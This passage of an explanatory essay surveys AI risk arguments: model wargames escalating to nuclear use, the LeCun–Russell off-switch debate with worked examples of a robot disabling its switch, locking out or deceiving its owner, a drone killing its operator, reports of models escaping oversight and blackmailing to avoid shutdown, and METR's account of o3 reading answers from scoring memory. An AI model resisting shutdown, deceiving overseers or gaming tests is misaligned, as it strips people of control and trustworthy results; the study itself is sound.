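However, the comparison with automated trading may exaggerate the speed of war. Trading programs can exchange thousands of contracts in seconds, whereas drones have to fly to their targets and eventually run out of ammunition. Leaders usually have time to stop a skirmish from becoming a war, as they have after human pilots shot down foreign aircraft. The argument is strongest where leaders believe that waiting would be fatal.

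Stanislav Petrov was the Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983 when a new warning system reported five American missiles. He thought it absurd that the United States would begin a nuclear war with only five, a consideration the system had not been designed to weigh, and he reported a malfunction. He was right. The satellites had misidentified sunlight reflected off clouds as launches. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

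Researchers are testing how language models, which armies may use as advisers, behave in such crises. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published simulations in 2024 in which a model played the leaders of eight imaginary countries. All five models they tested tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases some launched nuclear weapons. In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 per cent of the games.

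These studies are a good reason not to let a language model give orders, but they are poor predictors of war. The researchers chose the scenarios and the available moves, no model controlled real weapons, and a model that detects it is in a game may respond differently than it would in a real crisis. A high rate of escalation also means little without knowing how people would have played the same games. When Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a fictional crisis to national security experts and language models, the two groups made broadly similar choices but differed in many details.

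### Are human soldiers any better?

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller thinks critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier. Real soldiers get tired, frightened and angry, they see what they expect to see, and some deliberately kill civilians. Heller argues that machines free of these weaknesses could come to obey the law of war better than people do. A drone with nobody aboard can also wait and look again in situations where a soldier who hesitated might be killed.

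The Vincennes case supports Heller's argument, but Scharre gives a counterexample. On 17 April 1999, the crew of an American F-15E were steering a missile by camera towards a suspected radar in Serbia. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clear enough to show what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer guiding the missile steered it into an empty field. The recording later showed a church and nothing that anyone could positively identify as a radar. A missile guided only by its coordinates would have hit the church.

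Neither example shows whether people or machines are safer in general, and armies can use both together. An American system that defends bases against rockets and mortars tracks friendly aircraft and automatically will not fire near them, and a person also checks each target. Scharre favours combinations like this because the person and the machine can catch each other's mistakes. UNIDIR is less optimistic, pointing out that accidents with autopilots often result from how pilots and machines work together, and that pilots may no longer understand what the machine is doing when they have to intervene.

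To settle the matter, researchers would need to compare people, machines and combinations of the two on the same missions. They would have to count how often each attacked, how often each correctly held fire, and how many civilians each harmed. They would also need to measure the worst failures, because 20 mistakes in one afternoon might start a war even if the same number spread over 20 years would not.

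Rare failures are hard to measure. If a weapon completes n independent tests without a mistake, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it errs less than once in 10,000 encounters therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a mistake. Even that might not be enough, because in a million encounters with friendly forces, such weapons could still make up to 100 mistakes. The tests must also resemble the war in which the weapon will fight, where the enemy will try to create conditions that the tests didn't cover.

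Without such data, people tend to believe what suits them. Before the Challenger disaster, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. NASA lost a second shuttle fewer than 100 missions later, so the engineers' estimate was much more accurate.

Heller's comparison also concerns how well a weapon performs in each attack, but cheap weapons that risk no soldiers' lives may lead to more attacks. If autonomous drones made half as many mistakes per attack but armies attacked three times as often, total mistakes would rise by half.

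## Hostility and indifference: whether a machine needs a motive to do harm

A machine can harm people without hostility. In 2003, a Patriot battery killed two British airmen after its computer misclassified their aircraft as a missile. A machine might also attack someone without making a mistake, if doing so helped it reach its goal. This is harder to believe because people usually attack each other out of anger, fear or ambition, and a machine has none of these.

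### Where the wish to dominate comes from

In the 2019 *Scientific American* article "Don't Fear the Terminator," Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued against the fear of power-hungry machines. They describe intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal, but the goal has to come from somewhere else. Animals get theirs, including survival, from natural selection. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence helped individuals dominate others and have more offspring, so we tend to assume that intelligence and the urge to dominate go together. LeCun and Zador argue that because AI has not been through natural selection, it can be intelligent without an instinct to survive or rule.

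LeCun and Zador support this with examples from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, and female orangutans do not seek dominance. Males of both species sometimes fight over females. LeCun and Zador take this to suggest that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with motivation, and that no law of nature turns intelligent beings into conquerors. He also finds the usual disaster stories incoherent, because they require engineers who are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control without testing it. The machine itself must be able to do almost anything, yet be unable to understand what people meant.

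LeCun, Zador and Pinker are right to distinguish intelligence from goals, but many of the people they disagree with do so too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, calls this distinction the "orthogonality thesis". As Gallow explains in *Instrumental Divergence*, Bostrom takes it to mean that a machine could be extremely intelligent and want only to make paperclips. The same distinction implies that intelligence does not bring kindness any more than it brings a lust for power. The elephant example is also weaker than it seems. Males fight because only the strongest can mate, so dominance is useful to them, and controlling people might be useful to a machine too.

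LeCun wrote in 2016 that an AI could take over the world only if somebody had specifically designed it to be malevolent and unstoppable. Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from AI, answered in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016) that he knew of nobody worried about malevolent AI. He said the worry was about *instrumental goals*, which an agent pursues only because they help it reach another goal. Pursuing them might harm people incidentally.

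On this view, harm requires only a goal and an obstacle. A farmer who wants to drain a flooded field may destroy a beaver dam without disliking beavers. Two agents can get in each other's way even when their goals are compatible. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but they might still fight over the energy needed to make the changes.

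### The argument on Facebook

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the Facebook comments in which Stuart Russell and others challenged the article after LeCun shared it. Russell described a simple Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent moves between states, chooses actions and collects rewards. The agent is a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off before it reaches the coffee, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best strategy for fetching the coffee includes pressing that button. Russell stressed that nobody had given the robot hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

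LeCun gave five answers:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has any reason to preserve itself, and people can turn it off.
2. Nobody sensible would give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
3. Competent designers would include a way to add new terms to the objective later, much as education and laws shape human behaviour.
4. Physics limits even the most intelligent machine, and people could attack it physically. A virus is far less intelligent than a person but can kill one.
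5. A second machine, built only to neutralise the first, would win if it had similar computing resources.

The first answer works for a single cup of coffee, but it doesn't protect anyone who gets in the robot's way before the coffee is delivered. It also doesn't apply to a robot that must keep an office supplied with coffee indefinitely. The fourth is more reassuring about a kitchen robot than about software that can run on many computers. LeCun's example of a virus also counts against his broader case, because a virus kills without intelligence or malice. The fifth answer requires the second machine to have a well-chosen objective of its own. LeCun compared such machines to a police force with authority only over other AI systems.

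The second and third answers matter most because they do not deny that a badly designed machine would press the button. LeCun compared Russell's robot to a car without brakes and asked why anyone would build one. Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, agreed that it would be odd to let a robot kill people without teaching it that coffee is not worth a life. But Richard Mallah replied that there are too many such caveats to list, and that companies have strong incentives to sell AI before it is safe enough. Russell gave the example of Facebook, which had used a poor objective to choose what its users saw and later dropped it.

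Zador doubted that killing the person was the robot's best strategy, because people might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. If the robot was too powerful for retaliation to threaten it, it would have many gentler options, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that Zador had changed the problem, and that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the things he wanted to avoid.

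Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, thought the disagreement was about whether people could deal with objectives that don't match human values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, while Russell was unwilling to accept even that small a risk to humanity's survival. Bengio also worried that someone foolish or power-hungry might release a dangerous AI, however well others designed theirs.

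Towards the end, LeCun listed some points on which he thought they might agree. Nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objectives and must do so when bad effects appear. It should also be easy to train those objectives by interacting with the machine. He still disagreed that there was a high risk of accidentally building something that could threaten humanity's existence, but he expected mistakes, as with early jetliners that lost their wings. LeCun accepted that machines could do harm without hostility, and his optimism depended on engineers finding and fixing the problem in time.

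He also objected that almost no AI system was autonomous in 2019. Engineers trained systems in advance to meet an objective, and the systems then did their tasks without referring to it, so they could not invent new strategies for achieving it. This objection is less reassuring now that AI agents make their own plans and adjust them in response to feedback, as Tarsney notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025).

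### The coffee robot in numbers

A milder version of Russell's example shows what each side gets right. Suppose that delivering the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, there is a 5 per cent chance that the owner will switch it off first, and the time and effort of disabling the switch subtract 0.01. If the robot leaves the switch alone, it can expect a value of 0.95 on average. Disabling the switch guarantees delivery and yields 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, so the robot disables it.

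In general, the robot disables the switch if

p × V > c + f

where p is the chance that the owner would switch it off, V is the value of the delivery, c is the cost of disabling the switch, and f is any penalty that the designers attach to doing so. Here, p × V is 0.05 and c is 0.01, so any penalty above 0.04 makes the robot leave the switch alone. LeCun is right that designers can prevent a harmful act they have foreseen, and in this case they can do it cheaply.

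Russell said the robot would press its button even if the chance of interruption was tiny, but that is true only if pressing it does not reduce the robot's reward. If pressing it lowers the reward by 0.01, the robot leaves the switch alone when the chance is below 1 per cent. Zador also raised the possibility of retaliation. A 4 per cent chance that people would respond to a disabled switch by destroying the robot before it delivered the coffee would be enough to cancel the benefit.

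However, the threat of retaliation can deter a machine only if people can hurt it. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that countries can deter one another because their power is roughly comparable. People may be unable to deter a far more powerful AI.

A fixed penalty can also become too small. If the robot's task is worth 100, a 5 per cent chance of interruption lowers its expected value by 5, so the robot will accept a penalty of 0.05 to prevent the interruption. A designer who set the penalty for one cup of coffee would have to raise it for a more valuable job.

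The robot may also have other ways to avoid interruption. Suppose the designers add a penalty of 1 for disabling the switch but overlook two other methods that would also each guarantee the delivery.

| What the robot does | Cost | Value with no penalty | Value with a penalty for disabling the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Disables the switch | 0.01 | 0.99 | −0.01 |
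| Locks the owner out of the kitchen | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Sends a false message to get the owner out of the house | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The penalty stops the robot from touching the switch, so it locks the door instead. If the designers penalise that too, the robot sends the message. To make the robot behave, the designers must find every route that reduces its reward by less than 0.05, and a more inventive robot may find some they missed. This supports Russell, because each route needs its own penalty unless the designers can describe what all the routes have in common.

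Designers could try a general rule, such as penalising the robot for doing anything that prevents its owner from switching it off. But the robot would still need to recognise what counts as prevention. For example, it might be unclear whether making the coffee before the owner wakes up breaks the rule.

Another approach is to reward the robot for being off. If the reward is the same as for making coffee, the robot gains nothing by disabling the switch. But it also gains nothing by making coffee, and if making coffee takes any effort, it does better by getting its owner to press the switch. The robot resists shutdown if the reward for being off is too small, and misbehaves so that someone will turn it off if the reward is too large.

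Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, shows that the difficulty extends beyond this example. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and is otherwise good at its job. He proves theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to influence whether someone presses the button, even when they have to give something up to do so.

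### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing and operations for the US Air Force, told a military version of this story at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. In a simulated test, he said, a drone earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites, but a human operator had to approve each strike. When the operator refused permission, the drone killed the operator. After the trainers deducted points for this, the drone destroyed the communications tower the operator used to send it orders.

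The story spread around the world, but the Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military, though he still considered the outcome plausible.

The story is therefore not evidence that a drone has ever done this, but it follows the same logic as the coffee robot example. Suppose a drone earns one point for each missile site it destroys, and its operator refuses permission for two of ten sites. An obedient drone earns eight points, while one that kills its operator earns ten. Deducting three points for killing the operator would protect the operator but not the tower, which the drone could still destroy to earn ten. Johnson and Verdicchio argued that a chess robot could not kill anyone unless somebody gave it a weapon, but this drone has already been given one because it needs it for its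 job.

LeCun could answer that the drone in the story has a silly scoring system. Its designers could award points only for strikes the operator has approved, so the drone would gain nothing by killing the operator or cutting off communication. That would be an improvement, but the drone could still earn more points by making a harmless building look like a missile site on the operator's screen. The designers would then have to make sure the operator received accurate information.

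### Making the robot unsure of its objective

Russell wanted machines to be uncertain about what people want, rather than to be given a perfect objective. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016), he and his co-authors work out what difference this makes. Their robot tries to do what is best for a person but doesn't know exactly what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

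Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the coffee would benefit the owner, with a value of 1, and a 10 per cent chance that it would make the owner ill, with a value of −4. Unlike the robot, the owner can tell which is true.

- If the robot acts immediately, the expected value is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it waits, the owner accepts the coffee when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

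The robot does best by waiting, because the owner's decision gives it useful information. It has no separate drive to survive or obey. The original coffee robot treats its owner's attempt to switch it off as something that might stop the delivery, like a power cut, whereas this robot treats it as evidence that the delivery would be a mistake.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly, a robot of this kind never does better by disabling its off switch, and does better by leaving the switch alone when it is uncertain whether its action would be good or bad.

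The result is weaker if people make mistakes. Suppose the owner makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the coffee is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × e, or 0.9 − 1.3e. This is better than acting immediately only if e is below about 31 per cent. If the robot becomes 99 per cent sure that the coffee is good, the limit falls to about 4 per cent. If it becomes certain, it will disable the switch to avoid any chance of human error.

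Sometimes a machine should ignore a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with a toddler riding alone to preschool, where a big red off switch would be dangerous. But a robot that wrongly becomes certain of what people want will ignore an adult who tries to correct it, just as the car should ignore the toddler. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that, when people are not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. The paper warns against building AI with learning methods that ignore uncertainty.

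Unequal information can cause problems even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose the robot knows that the coffee is decaffeinated, but the owner doesn't and would switch the robot off to avoid the caffeine. The robot may then serve the owner better by disabling the switch. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when the person and the AI each see only part of the situation, the AI may avoid shutdown even when helping a perfectly rational person. Simple attempts to make the AI more deferential can backfire, according to the paper.

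In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) adds that an AI might not value learning, or might not be certain that it will learn what people prefer. The off-switch game also assumes a robot that is trying to do what is best for the person. Uncertainty about what is best gives such a robot a reason to accept correction, but the game doesn't show how to build a robot with that aim.

### Whether most goals favour power

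Critics of LeCun often make a stronger claim than the coffee example requires. In 2008, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that machines with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Bostrom developed this idea into the thesis of *instrumental convergence*, arguing that many intelligent agents would probably try to survive, keep their present goals, become more intelligent, improve their technology and gain resources, because these things help achieve a wide range of goals. Later writers often group these aims together as "power".

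In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) says that the instrumental convergence argument can conflate three claims: that power would help agents achieve many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He notes that money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people.

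Gallow likewise distinguishes what is useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him, but he doesn't try to become one because trying would take too much time and probably fail. He imagines a superintelligent machine that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. If it stopped to invent new technology or collect resources, the milk would be late. The coffee robot disables its switch because that takes little time or effort, but taking over the world to protect a milk delivery would take a lot of both.

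In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to give the general claim a mathematical basis. They define an agent's power, roughly, as how well it could expect to do from its present position, averaged over the rewards it might have. They then prove that positions with more options tend to give an agent more power, and that keeping options open tends to be best. Thorstad explains their results in detail.

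A simplified example illustrates the argument. Suppose an agent has to choose one of ten states, each with a different reward, and stay there forever. One of the states is being shut down. If we shuffle the ten rewards among the states in every possible way, shutdown has the highest reward in only a tenth of the arrangements. In this sense, "most" sets of rewards lead the agent to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that agents that care enough about the future will tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

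Thorstad objects that this kind of power need not threaten anyone. An agent that wants to save whales would also like to be in a good position to achieve its goal. Even an agent that avoids shutdown need not want to disempower humanity.

Thorstad also shows that the result depends on how many states there are. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland contains 91 states and there are nine others, it contains the best state in 91 per cent of the arrangements. So either we can make most agents safe by offering them Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent will treat all the ways of counting sheep as much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy with the second possibility, but if it is right, counting states doesn't tell us much about whether an agent will avoid shutdown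 either.

Thorstad's last objection is that engineers do not assign rewards by shuffling them. He would much rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. Swapping the values he places on those two outcomes would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Similarly, an AI's training may make some goals far more likely than others.

This is a convincing reason not to read the theorems as forecasts, but it doesn't show that training will produce good goals. Thorstad is optimistic partly because language models seem to understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. The answer was no, because its goal would be to save lives and reduce suffering. That counts against Pinker's brilliant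 but uncomprehending machine. But a model that gives the right answer in conversation may not act on it during a task. Cappelen and colleagues mention tests in which AI models tried to escape oversight, and one in which Claude tried to blackmail its supervisor to avoid being shut down.

Gallow also starts with randomly chosen desires, but uses decision theory to see which choices they would favour. He finds that the agent will lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, and give it more choices later. He doesn't find a general tendency to seek survival, resources or greater intelligence. He concludes that the argument gives at best weak support to the idea that superintelligent machines would cause a catastrophe by default. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the finding about present desires, arguing that a rational agent need not preserve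 its goals.

Tarsney partly defends the convergence thesis. He agrees that power is useful for most goals, but thinks this is often little help in predicting what an agent will do, because we can't always say which option gives it more power without knowing what it wants. For example, one machine may have more use for money and another for scientific knowledge. The thesis is more useful for prediction if the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because an option that lets it bring about any outcome is at least as good for any goal as one that allows only some outcomes. So the case for expecting a machine to seek power is stronger if it is far more capable than a coffee robot.

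Tarsney assumes that the agent always chooses whatever has the highest expected value, but Grace doubts that useful AI has to work like this. She imagines a range of systems, from a thermostat to one that would build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. Many useful systems might be nearer the thermostat. An AI that manages a shop could plan and forecast without looking for every possible way to increase profits. Similarly, employers often prefer workers who predictably follow rules. If systems that maximise a single goal tend to cause trouble, customers also have a reason not to buy them.

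However, Grace acknowledges that customers may accept more of this behaviour than is good for society, because some of the harm will fall on other people. She also argues that an AI's values could differ slightly from ours without causing a disaster, since people's values also differ from each other. We don't know how large a difference would be safe.

In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc criticises Cappelen and colleagues for inferring too quickly that conflict would lead to destruction. Countries have conflicting goals and seek power, but they don't usually try to exterminate one another. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but that doesn't mean he should always want more. Svarc says that establishing a serious danger to humanity would require showing that, for many plausible goals, an AI's best strategy would be to seek power even if this destroyed us.

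Cappelen and colleagues largely accept this and say that instrumental convergence is only one of several reasons for concern. They suggest splitting the risk into three probabilities: that an AI seeks power and self-preservation, that people treat it very badly, and that a catastrophe follows if both happen. They include bad treatment because an AI might have more reason to resist if people kept replacing it and frustrating its goals. With invented figures of 50, 20 and 30 per cent, the risk of catastrophe by this route would be 3 per cent.

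Svarc and Cappelen and colleagues argue about the destruction of humanity, which would require a machine to gain enormous power. A machine could do more ordinary harm with much less. The coffee robot will lock its owner out of the kitchen if the owner is an obstacle that is easy to remove, and the owner is locked out whether or not most other goals would have led the robot to do the same.

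## Misspecified objectives: how a system that does as it is told causes harm

The coffee robot locked its owner out because its designers had rewarded it only for coffee. Real designers are usually more careful, but they still have to use a *proxy*, something a machine can measure in place of what they want, such as clicks for interest or passed tests for working software. The proxy rarely matches what they want exactly.

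### Four kinds of failure

A machine can do harm even if its objective is fine, because a component can break. For example, a worn part can cause a runaway machine gun, which an armourer can fix by replacing the part.

Other machines work correctly but have an objective that leaves something out. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical household robot whose owner wants a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen. If the owner asks only for a clean attic, the robot may leave the other two rooms dirty.

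A system can also meet its objective through a loophole, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In 2016, OpenAI described a program trained to score as many points as possible in a boat-racing game. The boat could earn points by picking up bonuses along the course, so it went round in circles collecting them and never finished the race. The household robot does the job its owner asked for but neglects another, whereas the boat scores well without doing its job. Many researchers, including Skalse and colleagues, use "reward hacking" for both kinds of failure.

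In *goal misgeneralisation*, designers reward the right thing but the system learns to pursue something else. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which it starts at the left of each level and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, apparently because it had learned to go right.

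In another of their games, an agent collected keys to open chests and earned a reward for each chest it opened. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. The agent had learned to pursue keys as a goal in themselves, rather than only as a means of opening chests.

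Rewriting the objective would have helped the boat's designers. In CoinRun, the reward for reaching the coin was already correct, so the designers had to change the training instead. Langosco and colleagues think a skilful agent with the wrong goal, like the one in CoinRun, might be more dangerous than one that dies or gets stuck, because it can use its skills to bring about very bad outcomes.

### How optimisation drains what the objective omits

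It might seem harmless to leave something out of an objective if the system has no reason to touch it. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that the system often does have a reason. They make four main assumptions:

- People value several goods and always want more of each.
- The goods compete for limited resources, so at some point more of one means less of another.
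- The proxy counts only some of the goods, and rises whenever there is more of those.
- The system keeps going until it has raised the proxy as far as possible.

Their first theorem is that if such a system settles into a final state, every good missing from the proxy will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the system could give up a little of a missing good to produce more of a good the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the system would not yet have settled.

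Suppose a system divides ten units of water among wheat, cotton and a wetland. The true value of a division is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, so each extra unit given to the same use is worth less than the last. The designers forget the wetland and tell the system to maximise the sum for wheat and cotton. The system starts from an even three-way split and always gives the two crops equal amounts.

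| Water left for the wetland | Proxy (wheat and cotton) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.33 units | 3.65 | 5.48 |
| 2 units | 4.00 | 5.41 |
| 1 unit | 4.24 | 5.24 |
| 0.1 units | 4.45 | 4.77 |
| 0 units | 4.47 | 4.47 |

The proxy rises by 22 per cent while the true value falls by 18 per cent. Most of the damage comes near the end. Taking the first 1.33 units from the wetland lowers the true value by only 0.06, but taking the last tenth of a unit lowers it by 0.29 and raises the proxy by 0.02. A system that stopped early would do little harm, so the harm depends on how hard the system optimises as well as on its objective.

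The result is much worse when the objective omits something people need to survive. Suppose the omitted good is a village's drinking water instead of the wetland, and the villagers need at least one unit to live. When only one unit is left for them, the proxy is 4.24. Taking that unit raises the proxy to 4.47, so the system takes it and the villagers die. This happens without any hostility in the system or any intent to harm on the part of its designers.

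Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem shows, roughly, that a system that keeps optimising the proxy will eventually push people's welfare below any given level if any big enough change to the world is either impossible or undesirable and at least one omitted good can fall far enough. This can happen when goods have diminishing returns, as the water does, or take steadily more resources to produce.

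The theorems do not imply that every incomplete objective is harmful. If the counted and omitted goods don't compete, the system has no reason to reduce the omitted goods to increase the counted ones. Even when they do compete, optimising the proxy may help at first. If the wetland started with eight units and each crop with one, the true value would rise from 4.83 to 5.48 before falling to 4.47. People who judged the system by its early results would think it was a success.

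Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to make the system leave everything outside its objective unchanged. Then any gain in the proxy would be a real gain, but the designers would have to specify what to leave alone, and they may not have a complete list. The other is to keep updating the objective. When the wetland became scarce, people could add it in place of one of the crops.

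A proof that updating objectives works supports LeCun's view that people can correct a machine's objectives as problems appear. However, the proof assumes that the system wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to respond, and does not prevent them from changing its objective. If the system might destroy any amount of something people value but left out of its objective, for a tiny gain on that objective, they can rule out a loss only by switching it off immediately.

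In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) extend the argument to extremely capable AI. They accept that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can usually fix them by changing the objective. But they prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI will tend to cause a catastrophe if it pursues a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. To prevent this through the objective alone, designers would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what people want.

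Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. An agent that made random changes would probably do little harm, because writing a change that the company would accept takes skill. A superintelligent agent that maximised a score based on power cuts and simulation tests could do far more harm. Because the danger comes from competence, they find that limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results. Their proof assumes an agent that knows how its environment works and always finds the best strategy for its objective, which no existing system does. The proof is therefore a reason to be careful about giving fixed objectives to more capable systems, but it is only weak evidence of how often present ones do harm.

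### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues define precisely when a proxy can mislead. A proxy is *hackable* if there are two possible ways of behaving, x and y, such that

proxy(x) > proxy(y) and true(x) < true(y)

so that switching from y to x improves the score but makes things worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Suppose each clean room is worth 1 to the robot's owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1, and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0. The owner prefers two clean rooms to one, so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable if the robot's only choice is which rooms to clean. It leaves out the kitchen, but no choice of rooms has a higher score and a lower true value than another.

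However, the same proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random, because it then has more ways to behave. Suppose it tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, and does nothing else. On average, it scores 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. Cleaning only the kitchen scores lower, at 0, but is worth more, at 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is typical. If a system can choose any mixture of behaviours, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every mixture exactly as the true objective does, or if either the proxy or the true objective gives every mixture the same score. With a finite list of behaviours, useful unhackable proxies can exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this second result by adding the requirement that the behaviours on the list differ in more than one respect.

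By this definition, almost every imperfect proxy is hackable, including many that work well in practice, because the definition requires only that a bad trade exists, not that training would find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what designers worry about. It starts from a reference behaviour, such as the way people normally drive, and applies only to proxies that track the true objective under that behaviour. Such a proxy is hackable if the behaviour that scores best on it does worse than the reference on the true objective. The water system's proxy is also hackable by this definition if the reference is an even split, because the split that scores best on the proxy lowers the true value from 5.48 to 4.47.

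### What social media feeds optimise

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply their model to websites that rank posts and videos. In their example, a company cares about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. It leaves diversity and well-being out of the system's objective because they are harder to measure. Overall value rises at first, then levels off and falls as the system sacrifices diversity and well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell believe that real ranking systems contribute to misinformation, addiction and polarisation in this way.

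Russell has often used social media as a real-world example of a misspecified objective. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he argued that an algorithm that maximises clicks can change what users like, as well as find it, so that their clicks become easier to predict. This may push users towards more extreme views, even if nobody at the company intends it and the algorithm has no representation of what an opinion is.

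LeCun answered that Facebook had noticed such problems and no longer maximised clicks or used time spent in the app as a criterion. In 2018, Facebook started to favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions", measured by things like comments and shares. LeCun was right that designers can replace a bad proxy, but the new one was also flawed, because angry arguments produce comments too. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, from leaked company documents, that Facebook's own researchers had warned that the change rewarded outrage. Facebook later reduced the weight of some of the signals it used to measure these interactions.

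Later experiments give Russell partial support. In 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues published a study of Facebook and Instagram users around the 2020 American election. For three months, some users saw posts in chronological order instead of the order chosen by the companies' algorithms. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms. The researchers found no significant effect on polarisation. Critics later pointed out that Facebook had made emergency changes to its algorithm around the election, which may have affected the comparison.

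Smitha Milli and colleagues reported in 2025 that Twitter's ranking by engagement amplified angry posts hostile to the other political side. Users said these posts made them feel worse about that side, and they did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose. In another 2025 study, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues changed how many hostile political posts people saw on X for ten days, which shifted their feelings towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

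There is therefore good evidence that ranking by engagement can give people things they don't want, and weaker evidence that it has made whole societies more polarised. The experiments lasted days or months, so they can't rule out Russell's claim about slow changes in people's preferences. They also changed the feeds of only a small share of users, whose friends, newspapers and politicians were still responding to the unchanged feeds that everyone else saw.

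### Models that cheat on tests

Reward hacking is also common in recent language models, including those that write software. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, gives several examples in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one, METR asked OpenAI's o3 model to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The model wrote a program that found the correct answer in the scoring software's memory and returned it. The program also disabled part of the timing system, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast.

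How often o3 cheated depended on the task. METR detected reward hacking in 0.7 per cent of runs on one large set of tasks, but it was more than 43 times as common on another set, perhaps because the model could see exactly how the scoring worked there. On one task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. People who attempted METR's tasks could earn money for high scores, yet METR knows of only one person who cheated in a similar way. However, people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which a few did.

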